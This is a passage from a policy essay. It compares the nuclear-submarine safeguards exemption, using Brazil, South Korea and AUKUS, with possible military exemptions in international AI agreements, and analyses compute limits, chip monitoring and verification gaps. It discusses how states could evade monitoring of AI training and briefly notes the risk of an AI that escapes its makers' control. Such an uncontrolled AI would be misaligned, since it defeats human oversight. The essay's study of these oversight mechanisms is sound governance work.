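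Brazil wrote the first proposal and gave it to the IAEA on 25 May 2022. Talks began the next day, and Brazil explained which facilities the programme would use and which information it considered secret. Inspectors visited some of those facilities in October. In November the IAEA presented its own outline of safeguards measures, adapted to protect Brazil's secret information.

On 9 May 2023 the IAEA had to remind Brazil in writing that it owed early design information on its planned naval facilities. Brazil sent preliminary information on 25 May, six days before Grossi's first report to the Board on the programme.

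By Grossi's next report, in November 2024, the talks had become more practical and focused mainly on a prototype reactor on land. In September, Brazil had supplied updated design information for the reactor, and inspectors had tested a procedure for comparing the building with its declared design while protecting sensitive information. The IAEA had also proposed technical ways to protect secret information about the fuel, but the report does not describe them.

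Brazil has no Additional Protocol, so the IAEA also used France's to ask about foreign help with the programme. After press reports in March 2024 that France would continue to assist Brazil, the agency asked France for any information its protocol required. France replied in October that its cooperation on the submarine's conventional components had begun in 2008, and that it would keep reporting any aspects relevant to its legal obligations.

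Japan told the IAEA Board of Governors in November 2025 that Brazil and the agency had "accelerated" their technical discussions (Shimizu 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Rauf wrote in February 2026 that Brazil's talks had reportedly made more initial progress than Australia's, although other governments still lacked a clear understanding of the procedures.

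Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the *Álvaro Alberto* is now due 13 years late, and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The IAEA may still need to agree on terms before 2038, because Article 13 also covers prototypes and Brazil may need the article's special procedures when it fuels the reactor on land.

### South Korea's earlier attempts

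South Korea's interest in nuclear submarines is also much older than AUKUS. In 2003 President Roh Moo-hyun's government secretly started a submarine project, then dropped it in 2004 after the press revealed it. That year the country also came under IAEA scrutiny over undeclared experiments.

South Korea itself disclosed the nuclear experiments in August 2004, after its Additional Protocol came into force. The IAEA found that between 1982 and 2000 South Korean scientists had converted and enriched uranium and separated plutonium without reporting it. In a report that Rauf quotes, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, called the failure to report "a matter of serious concern".

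The scientists had made only about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, some of it enriched to 77 per cent, and less than a gram of plutonium. The Board criticised South Korea but did not report it to the UN Security Council. The experiments were not a bomb programme, but they are relevant to a submarine arrangement because they involved skills that a country could justify developing to make naval fuel, and because inspectors had missed them for years.

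South Korea's later record is good. The IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for it every year since 2007, according to the South Korean news site Pressian.

Successive South Korean governments returned to the idea of nuclear submarines. Moon Jae-in called for them during his 2017 presidential campaign, and his government reportedly asked the United States for fuel in 2020 without success. AUKUS did not immediately improve South Korea's chances. On the day of the announcement, a senior American official told reporters that sharing the technology with Australia was a "one-off" exception.

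### American consent and the plan of May 2026

AUKUS remained the only exception for four years. At a summit in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung asked President Trump to allow the supply of fuel for nuclear-powered submarines. Lee said diesel submarines could not stay submerged long enough to track North Korean and Chinese submarines. Trump announced his approval the next day and said South Korea would build the submarine at a South Korean-owned shipyard in Philadelphia. In November the two governments confirmed the approval in a joint fact sheet and agreed to work on ways to obtain fuel.

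Trump also supported South Korea's wish to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, which the United States had previously tried to prevent (Davenport 2026, *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*). By July 2026, the two countries' civil nuclear relationship had become "intertwined" with naval propulsion, deterrence and competition over nuclear exports, according to *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Connery 2026).

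South Korea's defence ministry published its basic plan for nuclear-powered submarines on 26 May 2026. It chose to develop and build them at home rather than in Philadelphia, and hopes to launch the first in the mid-2030s and bring it into service after the late 2030s. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said they would follow North Korean submarines more quickly and secretly than diesel boats can, so that South Korea could destroy any that carried nuclear weapons before they attacked.

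The fuel will be low-enriched. The plan gives no exact figure, but the United States has agreed to high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to below 20 per cent, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). South Korea wants to refuel as rarely as possible, which favours the upper end of that range. At that level, most of the enrichment work for a weapon is already done.

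The source of the fuel is less clear. Davenport understands the plan to mean that South Korea will produce it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines* (2026) leaves open whether South Korea will buy the fuel from the United States or enrich its own. The ministry promised only to secure and manage the fuel "in close communication with the United States", which is compatible with either. The fuel's source matters more for safeguards than the choice of shipyard because, as Davenport notes, South Korea could use the same enrichment technology to produce weapons-grade uranium.

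### Why South Korea needs a second American agreement

Trump's approval was a political decision and did not remove the legal restrictions on American nuclear exports. The civil nuclear agreement that the United States and South Korea signed in 2015 requires that American supplies be used only for peaceful purposes, and its definition of these excludes any military purpose. American companies therefore cannot use the agreement to supply submarine fuel or reactor technology, and South Korea cannot use uranium received under it in a submarine.

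Vice Foreign Minister Park Yoon-joo acknowledged after talks with American officials on 2 and 3 June 2026 that the fuel would require a "separate agreement", because the submarines involve the military use of nuclear energy. Australia also needed one, and the AUKUS agreement of 2024 could serve as a model. American law gives Congress a period in which it can try to block such an agreement.

Enriching uranium at home would not automatically solve the problem. The 2015 agreement lets the two governments approve enrichment up to 20 per cent in South Korea through a high-level commission, but only for civil use. South Korea also does not mine its own uranium, and imports may come with conditions. Exporters such as Canada and Australia sell uranium for peaceful purposes only. Australia's export policy excludes naval propulsion, so South Korea could not use Australian uranium to fuel submarines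 unless Australia changed its policy.

Under paragraph 14, some of these promises also concern the IAEA, so South Korea will have to trace the origin of its naval uranium and perhaps of the equipment that processed it. Brazil's task is easier because it mines uranium and developed its own centrifuges.

### South Korea's approach to the IAEA

South Korea discussed the submarines with the IAEA at a high-level meeting in December 2025. But Rauf complained in February 2026 that there was no evidence South Korea had officially reported its early plans, as its safeguards agreement required. Grossi visited Seoul in April and said that "technically sound agreements" with the agency were "indispensable", The Korea Times reported. He then sent the government a letter about its duty to supply information on the programme, according to Pressian, and the government agreed to supply it.

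On 16 June South Korean officials explained the basic plan to the IAEA in preliminary technical talks and said they intended to seek an arrangement under Article 14. They also said the submarines would use LEU, according to Edaily's *IAEA, 한국 핵잠 첫 보고서…"안전조치 협력 만족" 평가* (2026). Earlier that month Grossi had said the programme should raise no proliferation concerns if the two sides concluded a solid and specific arrangement (The Korea Times' *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* (2026)), but they had hardly begun to negotiate one.

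On 7 September, Grossi told the Board that South Korea had formally notified the Secretariat of its intention to start consultations on an Article 14 arrangement and that it had supplied the relevant declarations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

Grossi's first report on the programme went to the Board in November 2026. A South Korean foreign ministry official said the IAEA had confirmed that the country had met its reporting obligations under its safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol. The ministry called the report "a good first step" (Jung, 2026, *IAEA gives positive assessment of S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project*). The agency said it was "satisfied" with South Korea's cooperation. Technical talks will continue in 2027.

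South Korea was praised for keeping the IAEA informed, which it did after some prompting. Other governments cannot tell from this praise whether inspectors will be able to check the submarines, because South Korea has no naval reactor or fuel yet and the two sides have not agreed on any terms.

At the November Board meeting, China objected to the South Korean talks, as it had to Australia's, and argued that all IAEA member states should have a role. A US State Department spokesperson answered that the agency has the authority to negotiate the safeguards, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026).

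### Did AUKUS spread the demand?

Only Canada invoked the exemption in the almost fifty years before AUKUS, while Australia, Brazil and South Korea all invoked it or used the equivalent article in the five years after. This increase is weaker evidence for Grossi's warning than it seems, because when a government approached the IAEA is a poor guide to when it began to want submarines.

| Country | Interest began | Main reason the government gave | Planned fuel | Approach to the IAEA |
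|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | By 1987 | Patrolling Arctic waters | HEU from Britain or LEU from France | Late 1980s, dropped in 1989 |
| Brazil | 1979 | Defending its coast and mastering the technology | Home-made LEU | Asked for special procedures in December 2021 |
| Iran | By 2012 | Response to American sanctions, in 2016 | Undecided | Reported a decision in 2018 but asked for no arrangement |
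| South Korea | By 2003 | Tracking North Korean submarines | LEU, source undecided | Gave notice under Article 14 by September 2026 |

If AUKUS had created much new demand, one would expect requests from countries that had shown no earlier interest. Brazil and South Korea had both shown interest before AUKUS. Japan comes closer to being a new case. In November 2025 its defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that Japan should not rule out nuclear submarines and noted that Australia and South Korea were both going to have them. This is the kind of imitation Grossi had in mind, although China's growing navy also gives Japan a reason to want them. Three months later, Rauf did not count Japan among the countries seeking nuclear submarines.

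AUKUS had more effect on supply, and South Korea is the main evidence. The United States reportedly refused to provide it with fuel in 2020 but approved the submarines in 2025. Trump was president both times, so a change of president cannot explain the reversal, and North Korea's nuclear arsenal was already a serious threat in 2020. However, several other things had changed by 2025.

AUKUS made it harder for the United States to refuse South Korea, which had been asking for naval reactor technology for years. Before 2021, American officials could say that they shared it only with Britain, a nuclear-weapon state. Afterwards they had to explain why Australia deserved it and South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, did not, and calling AUKUS a one-off was a weak answer.

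In March 2025 North Korea also released pictures of what it described as a nuclear-powered submarine under construction, which gave Lee a better military argument than Moon had in 2020. Trump's approval was part of a larger trade deal in which South Korea promised to invest heavily in the United States, including in its shipyards. His insistence on building in Philadelphia suggests that shipbuilding jobs mattered at least as much to him as Australia's example.

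The evidence does not show how much each of these causes contributed. AUKUS probably weakened American opposition, but it was not enough by itself, because the United States continued to refuse for four years after AUKUS was announced. Without AUKUS, South Korea would still have asked, and Trump might still have agreed in exchange for investment.

The choice of fuel is evidence that Brazil and South Korea are not simply copying AUKUS. Australia will receive HEU, whereas Brazil and South Korea plan to use LEU. Brazil made that choice long before AUKUS, and American consent to South Korea covers only fuel enriched to below 20 per cent. So far, AUKUS has not started a trade in weapons-grade submarine fuel.

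### In what sense is AUKUS a precedent?

People who call AUKUS a precedent may mean that it changes the law, sets a procedure, or makes it politically harder to refuse the next country. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

AUKUS has set little legal precedent so far. An arrangement between Australia and the IAEA would bind only those two, and they have not concluded one. Under international law, later practice can influence how lawyers interpret a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on what the words mean. A single arrangement would be weak evidence of agreement, particularly if China and others objected to it. It would be most relevant to South Korea, whose Article 14 matches Australia's. Brazil's Article 13 is worded differently, and Brazil might also conclude its arrangement first, in which case that arrangement would be the precedent Australia had to address.

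Rauf recalls that the AUKUS partners first spoke of setting the highest non-proliferation standard for every country, but that under pressure, notably from China, they later said they were defining terms only for their own programme. This protects Australia from the accusation that it is making rules for other countries. But it also makes it harder for the partners to insist later that South Korea or Brazil accept every check that Australia does.

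A procedural precedent already exists. In all three cases, the state has negotiated directly with the Secretariat and Grossi has reported to the Board. The IAEA has reminded every government involved that it must supply information before there is any fuel to inspect. Grossi has promised to send Brazil's finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", the same phrase he uses for Australia's.

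Australia has an interest in others following the same path, because each case that goes through the Secretariat makes it harder to argue that the next one needs a different route. In November 2025 it told the IAEA Board that it supported this approach for Brazil and firmly opposed "parallel processes", its term for the wider talks among governments that China has demanded. The United States took a similar position on South Korea a year later. Part of the procedure predates AUKUS, since the promise to involve the Board goes back to the Secretariat's 1978 letter to Australia.

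AUKUS has made it harder for the United States to refuse an ally's request for nuclear submarines on principle, but it has not persuaded other countries to accept restrictions like Australia's ban on naval enrichment. Brazil enriches its own uranium, and South Korea has won American support for learning to do so, officially for its power stations. South Korea could still follow Australia's example and buy its submarine fuel from the United States. The United States could insist on this in the separate agreement that the two governments now have to negotiate.

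## Is the submarine exemption a good comparison for military AI?

The submarine exemption is a good comparison for the politics of exempting military AI, but not for inspection. Armed forces would want the same secrecy for AI as navies want for reactors, and the first country to use an exemption would influence the terms for the rest. But inspectors can count uranium and a state can return it, whereas anyone who holds a trained AI model can copy it. An AI exemption might also cover the systems the agreement was meant to limit, whereas Paragraph 14 exempts reactor fuel and leaves the ban on nuclear explosives in force.

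### What do existing AI rules exclude?

The EU's 2024 AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled the exclusion in the last stage of their talks, and national security will probably be hard to separate from public security.

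Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies excluding military AI partly on the grounds that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to member states. The recital also brings a military system back within the Act's scope if someone later uses it for civilian purposes or policing. This resembles the return to safeguards under paragraph 14, but the Act does not require anyone to tell a regulator which systems are excluded, so the regulator would have to discover the change of use itself.

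The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, though these activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The European Commission (2025) explains that matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of the Convention" at all, in line with the Council of Europe's statute. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security provision as a "blanket exemption".

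In August 2025 the United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments and other interested groups. The founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), says the activities of both are "limited to the non-military domain". The exclusion widened during drafting. In the second revision of the draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military" only described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third revision applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the final text extended it to everything the panel and the dialogue do. The UN discusses military AI separately, and the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies to military AI.

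| Rule | What it excludes | What still applies | Must the state tell anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | The Act, once someone uses the system for another purpose | No |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence, and national security if a government chooses | For national security, international law and respect for democratic institutions | No |
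| UN panel and dialogue | All military AI | Nothing in the resolution | No |
| Paragraph 14 | Nuclear material in a non-explosive military use | The ban on explosives, reports on quantity and composition, and the return to safeguards | Yes, and it must agree an arrangement with the IAEA |

Even paragraph 14, the supposed loophole, requires far more of a government than any of these AI rules. The comparison is a little unfair, because none of the AI rules limits how powerful an AI system may be. The AI Act regulates products, the convention protects human rights, and the UN panel writes non-binding reports. A broad military exclusion would do much more damage in an agreement to limit dangerous AI, and negotiators might well copy the wording of the existing exclusions.

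### How do proposals for an AI agreement treat armed forces?

Early proposals often avoided the problem. In 2023, Trager and others proposed an international organisation that would cover only civilian AI. The organisation would certify countries' regulation, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety, and would not inspect companies or data centres itself.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an agency closer to the IAEA to monitor companies and large data centres. Belfield models its mandate on the IAEA's Statute, but where the IAEA must ensure that its help does not "further any military purpose", the AI agency would ensure that nobody develops or deploys advanced AI in an unsafe or insecure way. That wording includes no exemption for armed forces and no method for inspecting them.

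*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty with no military exemption. The treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until people know how to do so safely. It bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments promise to obey these limits themselves and to enforce them on everyone in their jurisdiction, so the limits apply to armies too.

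As a concession to military secrecy, the draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for inspectors at sites that are sensitive for national security. Scher and colleagues expect some armed forces and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all, but they would still require proof that these data centres were not doing banned training. They admit that treating sites differently might look unfair.

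The draft also allows exceptions to the training limits, but its examples are safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A military model would qualify only if the head of the treaty's technical body judged it safe and neither the United States nor China vetoed the decision.

Paragraph 14 and this draft both keep the basic ban in force for the military and relax only the checks, but paragraph 14 relaxes them further. Under paragraph 14, ordinary safeguards stop, and the IAEA is guaranteed only reports. Under the draft, if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a group of AI chips, the owner must switch the chips off.

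Other proposals focus on where military AI is or what it does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where an inspection could expose unrelated secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says an agreement might include limits on large models specialised for military purposes.

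*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes reversing the usual exemption by limiting computing power for military AI but not for civilian AI. General limits are contentious because they could harm innovation, privacy and competitiveness, so a limit on military systems alone might be easier to agree on. But a government could train a powerful model as a civilian project and then give it to the army, so inspectors would probably have to monitor civilian training too.

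### Has anyone used the submarine case?

Few writers on AI, if any, have drawn on naval propulsion or AUKUS. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. It covers the Manhattan Project, arms races, the IAEA and the regulation of power stations, but does not mention submarines. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's model safeguards agreement for its rule on protecting confidential information, but not for paragraph 14. Miotti and Wasil's draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also takes principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

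The omission is surprising, because *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the IAEA the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally. One likely reason is that people who propose an "IAEA for AI" are mainly interested in how inspections work, while paragraph 14 is about their limits.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even when the two differ greatly, because the comparison can identify policies that would fail for AI. The submarine case is useful in this way too.

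### Where does the comparison hold?

The two cases are most alike in their need for secrecy. A navy hides its fuel design, and an army would want to hide a model's training data and test results for the same reason, since an enemy could use them to learn what the model can do and how to defeat it. Yet inspectors need some of this information. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a government to report all the code and data for any training run between the draft's two limits. Inspectors would see the data under supervision and could not take any away, but many armies would still refuse.

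Belfield describes an AI counterpart to the information barriers proposed for submarine fuel, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the computation. Neither method is ready for use on military systems. Scher and colleagues think on-chip monitoring features that a government could not easily defeat would take another two to five years to develop.

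A data centre is easier for inspectors to find than a submarine. It stays in one place, it needs a large power supply, and its location doesn't have to be secret in the way a submarine's does. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 top-end chips. Learning what the chips were doing would be harder.

Civilian and military work also share facilities in both fields. A data centre can train models for hospitals and an army, just as an enrichment plant can supply power stations and a navy. The stages of production are similar too. Pre-training gives a model general abilities by training it on huge amounts of data. Post-training then adapts the model, usually with much less computing. Pre-training resembles enrichment because it takes most of the effort and its product suits many customers. Post-training on secret military data is more like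 making naval fuel, which turns ordinary uranium into a shape that the navy wants to keep secret.

The drafters of paragraph 14 agreed that enrichment would stay under safeguards even when it was done for a navy. Without a similar understanding for AI, a government could call a general-purpose training run military because the army would be one of the model's users. The word "exclusively" in the EU AI Act's military exemption partly prevents this, since a model that also has civilian users does not qualify.

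The supply chains are also similar. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nuclear material and advanced AI chips both have civilian and military uses, cost a lot to produce, can be counted and come from a small number of suppliers. AI's supply chain is more concentrated. According to Belfield, each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

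Suppliers can use this position to impose conditions. Britain and the United States will not deliver submarine fuel until Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA, and countries that make chips could likewise refuse to sell to a military that rejected inspection. This would work less well against a country that can make its own chips, and Scher and colleagues note that China's supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

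The first country to use an exemption would probably set a precedent for military AI as well, because this political effect doesn't depend on the technology. If a trusted democracy were the first to exempt a military AI project, less trusted governments could cite it to justify their own exemptions, as Acton fears they will cite Australia.

Paragraph 14 went almost unused for half a century because few countries could build or buy a nuclear submarine. Armed forces already use AI, however, so states could claim a military exemption on the day an AI agreement came into force. Negotiators would not have decades to settle the details, and the first states to claim the exemption would probably include the strongest military powers, which could insist on looser terms than Australia can.

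### What is the AI equivalent of uranium?

An AI system depends on the chips that train and run it and on the model itself, a file of numbers called weights that training produces. Chips behave somewhat like uranium, but weights do not.

Taking 25 kg of uranium from a store leaves it 25 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so a count would show nothing missing and a seal on the original machine could remain intact. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Hatz reports that even Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI through its chips, accept that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

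Safeguards on submarine fuel resume when the fuel returns to peaceful use, but an army could not return an AI model in the same way, because it could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. It might also give the weights to a civilian company or lose them to a thief, and the agreement would provide no way to get them back.

Chips are much easier to account for. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would have to keep all but small groups of chips in declared facilities and update a register of them every 90 days. If a military borrowed some of these chips, inspectors could check the serial numbers when it returned them, but the military would still have the model it had trained on them. A submarine's core, by contrast, comes back with less uranium-235 than it had at the start, and what is left is less suitable for a weapon.

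The amount that matters also changes faster for AI. The IAEA can use the same benchmark of 25 kg of uranium-235 for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Their draft therefore restricts research and lets officials lower the limits. An exemption that lasted 30 years, like the one for a submarine core, would cover far more dangerous systems at the end than at the beginning.

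*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation". The agency might have inspectors and a board but no way to measure AI's abilities as reliably as inspectors can weigh uranium. Training compute is a partial substitute while training methods stay the same, but it measures the effort that went into a model and only roughly indicates what the model can do.

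### How fast could an exempt data centre break the rules?

Getting bomb material out of a submarine reactor would probably take months, whereas a data centre can switch from running an existing model to training a new one without visible building work.

The table shows how long groups of chips would take to complete training runs of different sizes. The first two columns of times come from Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their top speed. The last column applies the same assumption to a run of 10²⁶ operations, Belfield's 2024 threshold for the most advanced models. The number of chips is measured in units of one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip from 2022.

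| Number of chips | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |

Real training runs need preparation and often break down, so these are best-case figures. Even so, an exempt centre with 10,000 chips could complete a run at the draft's upper limit in little more than a day. Monthly inspections are frequent enough for fresh highly enriched uranium, but by the time inspectors reached the centre, the chips would probably be back on permitted work.

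Scher and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring of every large group of chips. They also describe a physical restriction similar to Australia's welded reactors. With 2025 methods, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one. If inspectors allowed only slow cables between the chips, the army could use its existing models but could not easily train new ones. Replacing the cables would take time, and a camera could record it. But new training methods might need less communication between chips, and an army that wanted to improve its models would object to the restriction.

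### Would the exemption cover the thing the agreement forbids?

Paragraph 14 applies only to military uses that the Non-Proliferation Treaty never banned, so the fear is that a lawful activity could conceal an unlawful one.

A military exemption from a limit on AI training would differ from the submarine exemption because the exempt model could exceed the limit. A closer nuclear equivalent would be a clause letting countries build nuclear weapons as long as their armies owned them, which few people would accept as a minor exception to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

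The objection depends on what the AI agreement limits. If it banned a particular use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, a model that planned supply convoys would be like a submarine reactor, military but permitted. A limit on training compute would also permit many military systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks. An army would not need an exemption for a small model that recognises vehicles in drone footage, because it could train one well below the limit. Only the large, general systems would need an exemption, and they are the main reason for having the agreement.

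*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that computing power is more closely related to danger in military AI than in AI generally. This is a hypothesis, and the usefulness of small models for narrow tasks is some evidence against it. If the hypothesis is right, it is another reason not to exempt armed forces from a limit on training compute.

Trust in a country also matters less with AI. Many governments accept Australia's plan because they believe Australia will not try to build a bomb, and nobody can divert submarine fuel into a weapon by accident. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and can no longer be controlled. A well-meaning military could create such a system by mistake. For people who take this risk seriously, a country's good record is no reason to exempt it, though people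 who consider the risk unlikely will see less difference between submarines and AI.

### What if the main developers are the ones exempted?

Paragraph 14 matters only to countries without nuclear weapons. A country that uses it negotiates with an agency that the great powers support, and may depend on one of those powers for fuel.

The United States and China lead the development of AI and have the strongest militaries. If both exempted their armed forces, the agreement would not cover the projects most likely to reach dangerous levels first. Other countries would also find it difficult to refuse them an exemption. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the two countries are the first members of the governing council, and each has a veto.

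This makes the two-tier structure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a closer comparison than its submarine clause. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and others that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep advanced AI from everyone else while continuing their own military work. Such a deal could slow the spread of AI, but would do little about the risks from the two countries' own systems. Other governments would also resent it, as many have resented the nuclear treaty's two tiers.

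Treaties between the two nuclear superpowers offer another model, because they opened military sites to inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors were stationed at the gates of former missile plants for up to 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles leaving the plants and in some cases x-ray them, but could not enter the plants. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for monitoring a data centre from outside by its power use, heat and network traffic. But they think reliable checks would also need cameras, monitoring devices on the chips or inspectors inside. The treaty shows that rival powers have accepted checks on military sites when both wanted the limits enough.

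### Does the nuclear record support military exemptions?

There is a serious argument that the comparison is a good one. Leaving naval propulsion out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have helped win the agreement of countries such as Italy and the Netherlands, which wanted to keep that option open. The treaty now has about 190 members, and no country is known to have made a bomb from material released under paragraph 14.

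Brazil is perhaps the best evidence. The 1991 agreement put its navy's previously uninspected enrichment plants under safeguards while keeping the submarine project alive. Brazil might have refused inspection if that had meant giving up the submarine. On this view, inspectors gained access to existing enrichment plants in exchange for losing some access to a submarine that still has not been built.

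Supporters of an AI exemption could add that private companies have trained most of the leading models. An agreement limited to civilian AI would therefore cover much of the most advanced work, and it might be the only kind the United States and China would sign.

The safety record is weak evidence, because no country has completed the paragraph 14 procedure. We also cannot know whether Italy, the Netherlands or Brazil would have stayed out of the treaty without an exemption. Neither Italy nor the Netherlands ever built a nuclear submarine, and both remained in the treaty, so the exemption may have mattered less to them than they suggested during the talks.

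Another problem with the argument about private companies is that an exemption would give governments a reason to move the work into military programmes. A company facing a limit on its next model could train it under a defence contract. Paragraph 14 leaves less room for this, because uranium enrichment for a navy stays under safeguards.

Brazil's case supports offering armed forces something in return for joining an AI agreement, such as less intrusive inspections or strong protection for secrets. It gives much less support for letting them exceed the agreement's limits. Brazil kept its submarine program, but it had to accept inspectors at its enrichment plants and give up any right to nuclear weapons.

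## What would a limited military exemption in an AI agreement have to say?

A limited exemption would have to specify how many chips a government may take out of inspection, for how long, what it may use them for, and what inspectors may still measure. The number of chips matters most. If there are too few to complete a large training run before the exemption expires, inspectors do not need to know what the military does with them. No monitoring method available today could give the same assurance about a large military data centre.

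### Six gaps to close

Paragraph 14 left several questions to later negotiation, and Australia and the IAEA are still negotiating them. The drafters of an AI agreement could settle the equivalent questions in the text. The last column of the table shows which provisions already appear in a published draft and which are only inferences from the nuclear case.

| Question | Gap in paragraph 14 | Possible AI rule | Basis |
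|---|---|---|---|
| Which stages are exempt? | No definition of military activity | Running models, and training below the limit, but never chip production or larger training runs | Scher and colleagues' draft tracks production; the rest is inference |
| Who approves? | "The Agency" could mean several bodies | One named body, with a deadline; chips stay under inspection until it decides | Inference |
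| What must the state report? | Only total quantity and composition | Each chip's type, serial number and location, plus a running total of operations | The draft has a chip register; the running total is inference |
| How long does it last? | No maximum | One year, renewable only by a new decision | Inference |
| What may inspectors check from outside? | Disputed | Chip numbers, power use and network traffic, as binding duties | The draft lists the methods; applying them to exempt chips is inference |
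| How does a system return? | No definition of peaceful activity | Chips return by serial number, and the state declares any model that leaves the site | Inference |

Chip production is the easiest stage to keep under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates advanced packaging. Inspectors could therefore register each chip before any army bought it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They must also count broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so that a government could not account for missing chips by claiming they had broken.

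Paragraph 14's ban on judging the military activity is worth copying. If the same quota applies whatever the purpose, the approving body can check that it is met without asking whether the chips are used to plan supply convoys or choose targets. The safety review and vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft would instead require an army to explain its project to its main rival.

The exemption should last only a short time because AI methods improve quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year. At that rate, chips exempted for three years could, by the end of that period, produce models that would have needed 27 times as much computing at the start.

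The rule on return has to cover models as well as chips. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a limit of 10²⁶, and gives it to the army, which secretly trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵. Neither stage exceeds the limit on its own, but the total does. The agreement therefore has to count all the operations used to train a model, across every site. Scher and colleagues partly address this with a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that existed before the agreement.

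### An invented case: 100,000 military chips

In this invented case, an agreement requires inspection of any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A government declares 100,000 chips military. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and on average the army gets 40 per cent of that speed. In 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 million = 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

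The chips could cross the limit in one exempt month, and could cross it twelve times in a year. The invented limit is within the range of real proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and the four that set a ceiling on training put it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The same chips would reach the lowest ceiling in seven hours and the highest in about nine and a half months.

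Scher and colleagues get 12 days for the same job instead of 29, because they assume slightly higher utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. An agreement therefore has to define what counts as an operation. Their draft counts the operations actually performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### The case under three clauses

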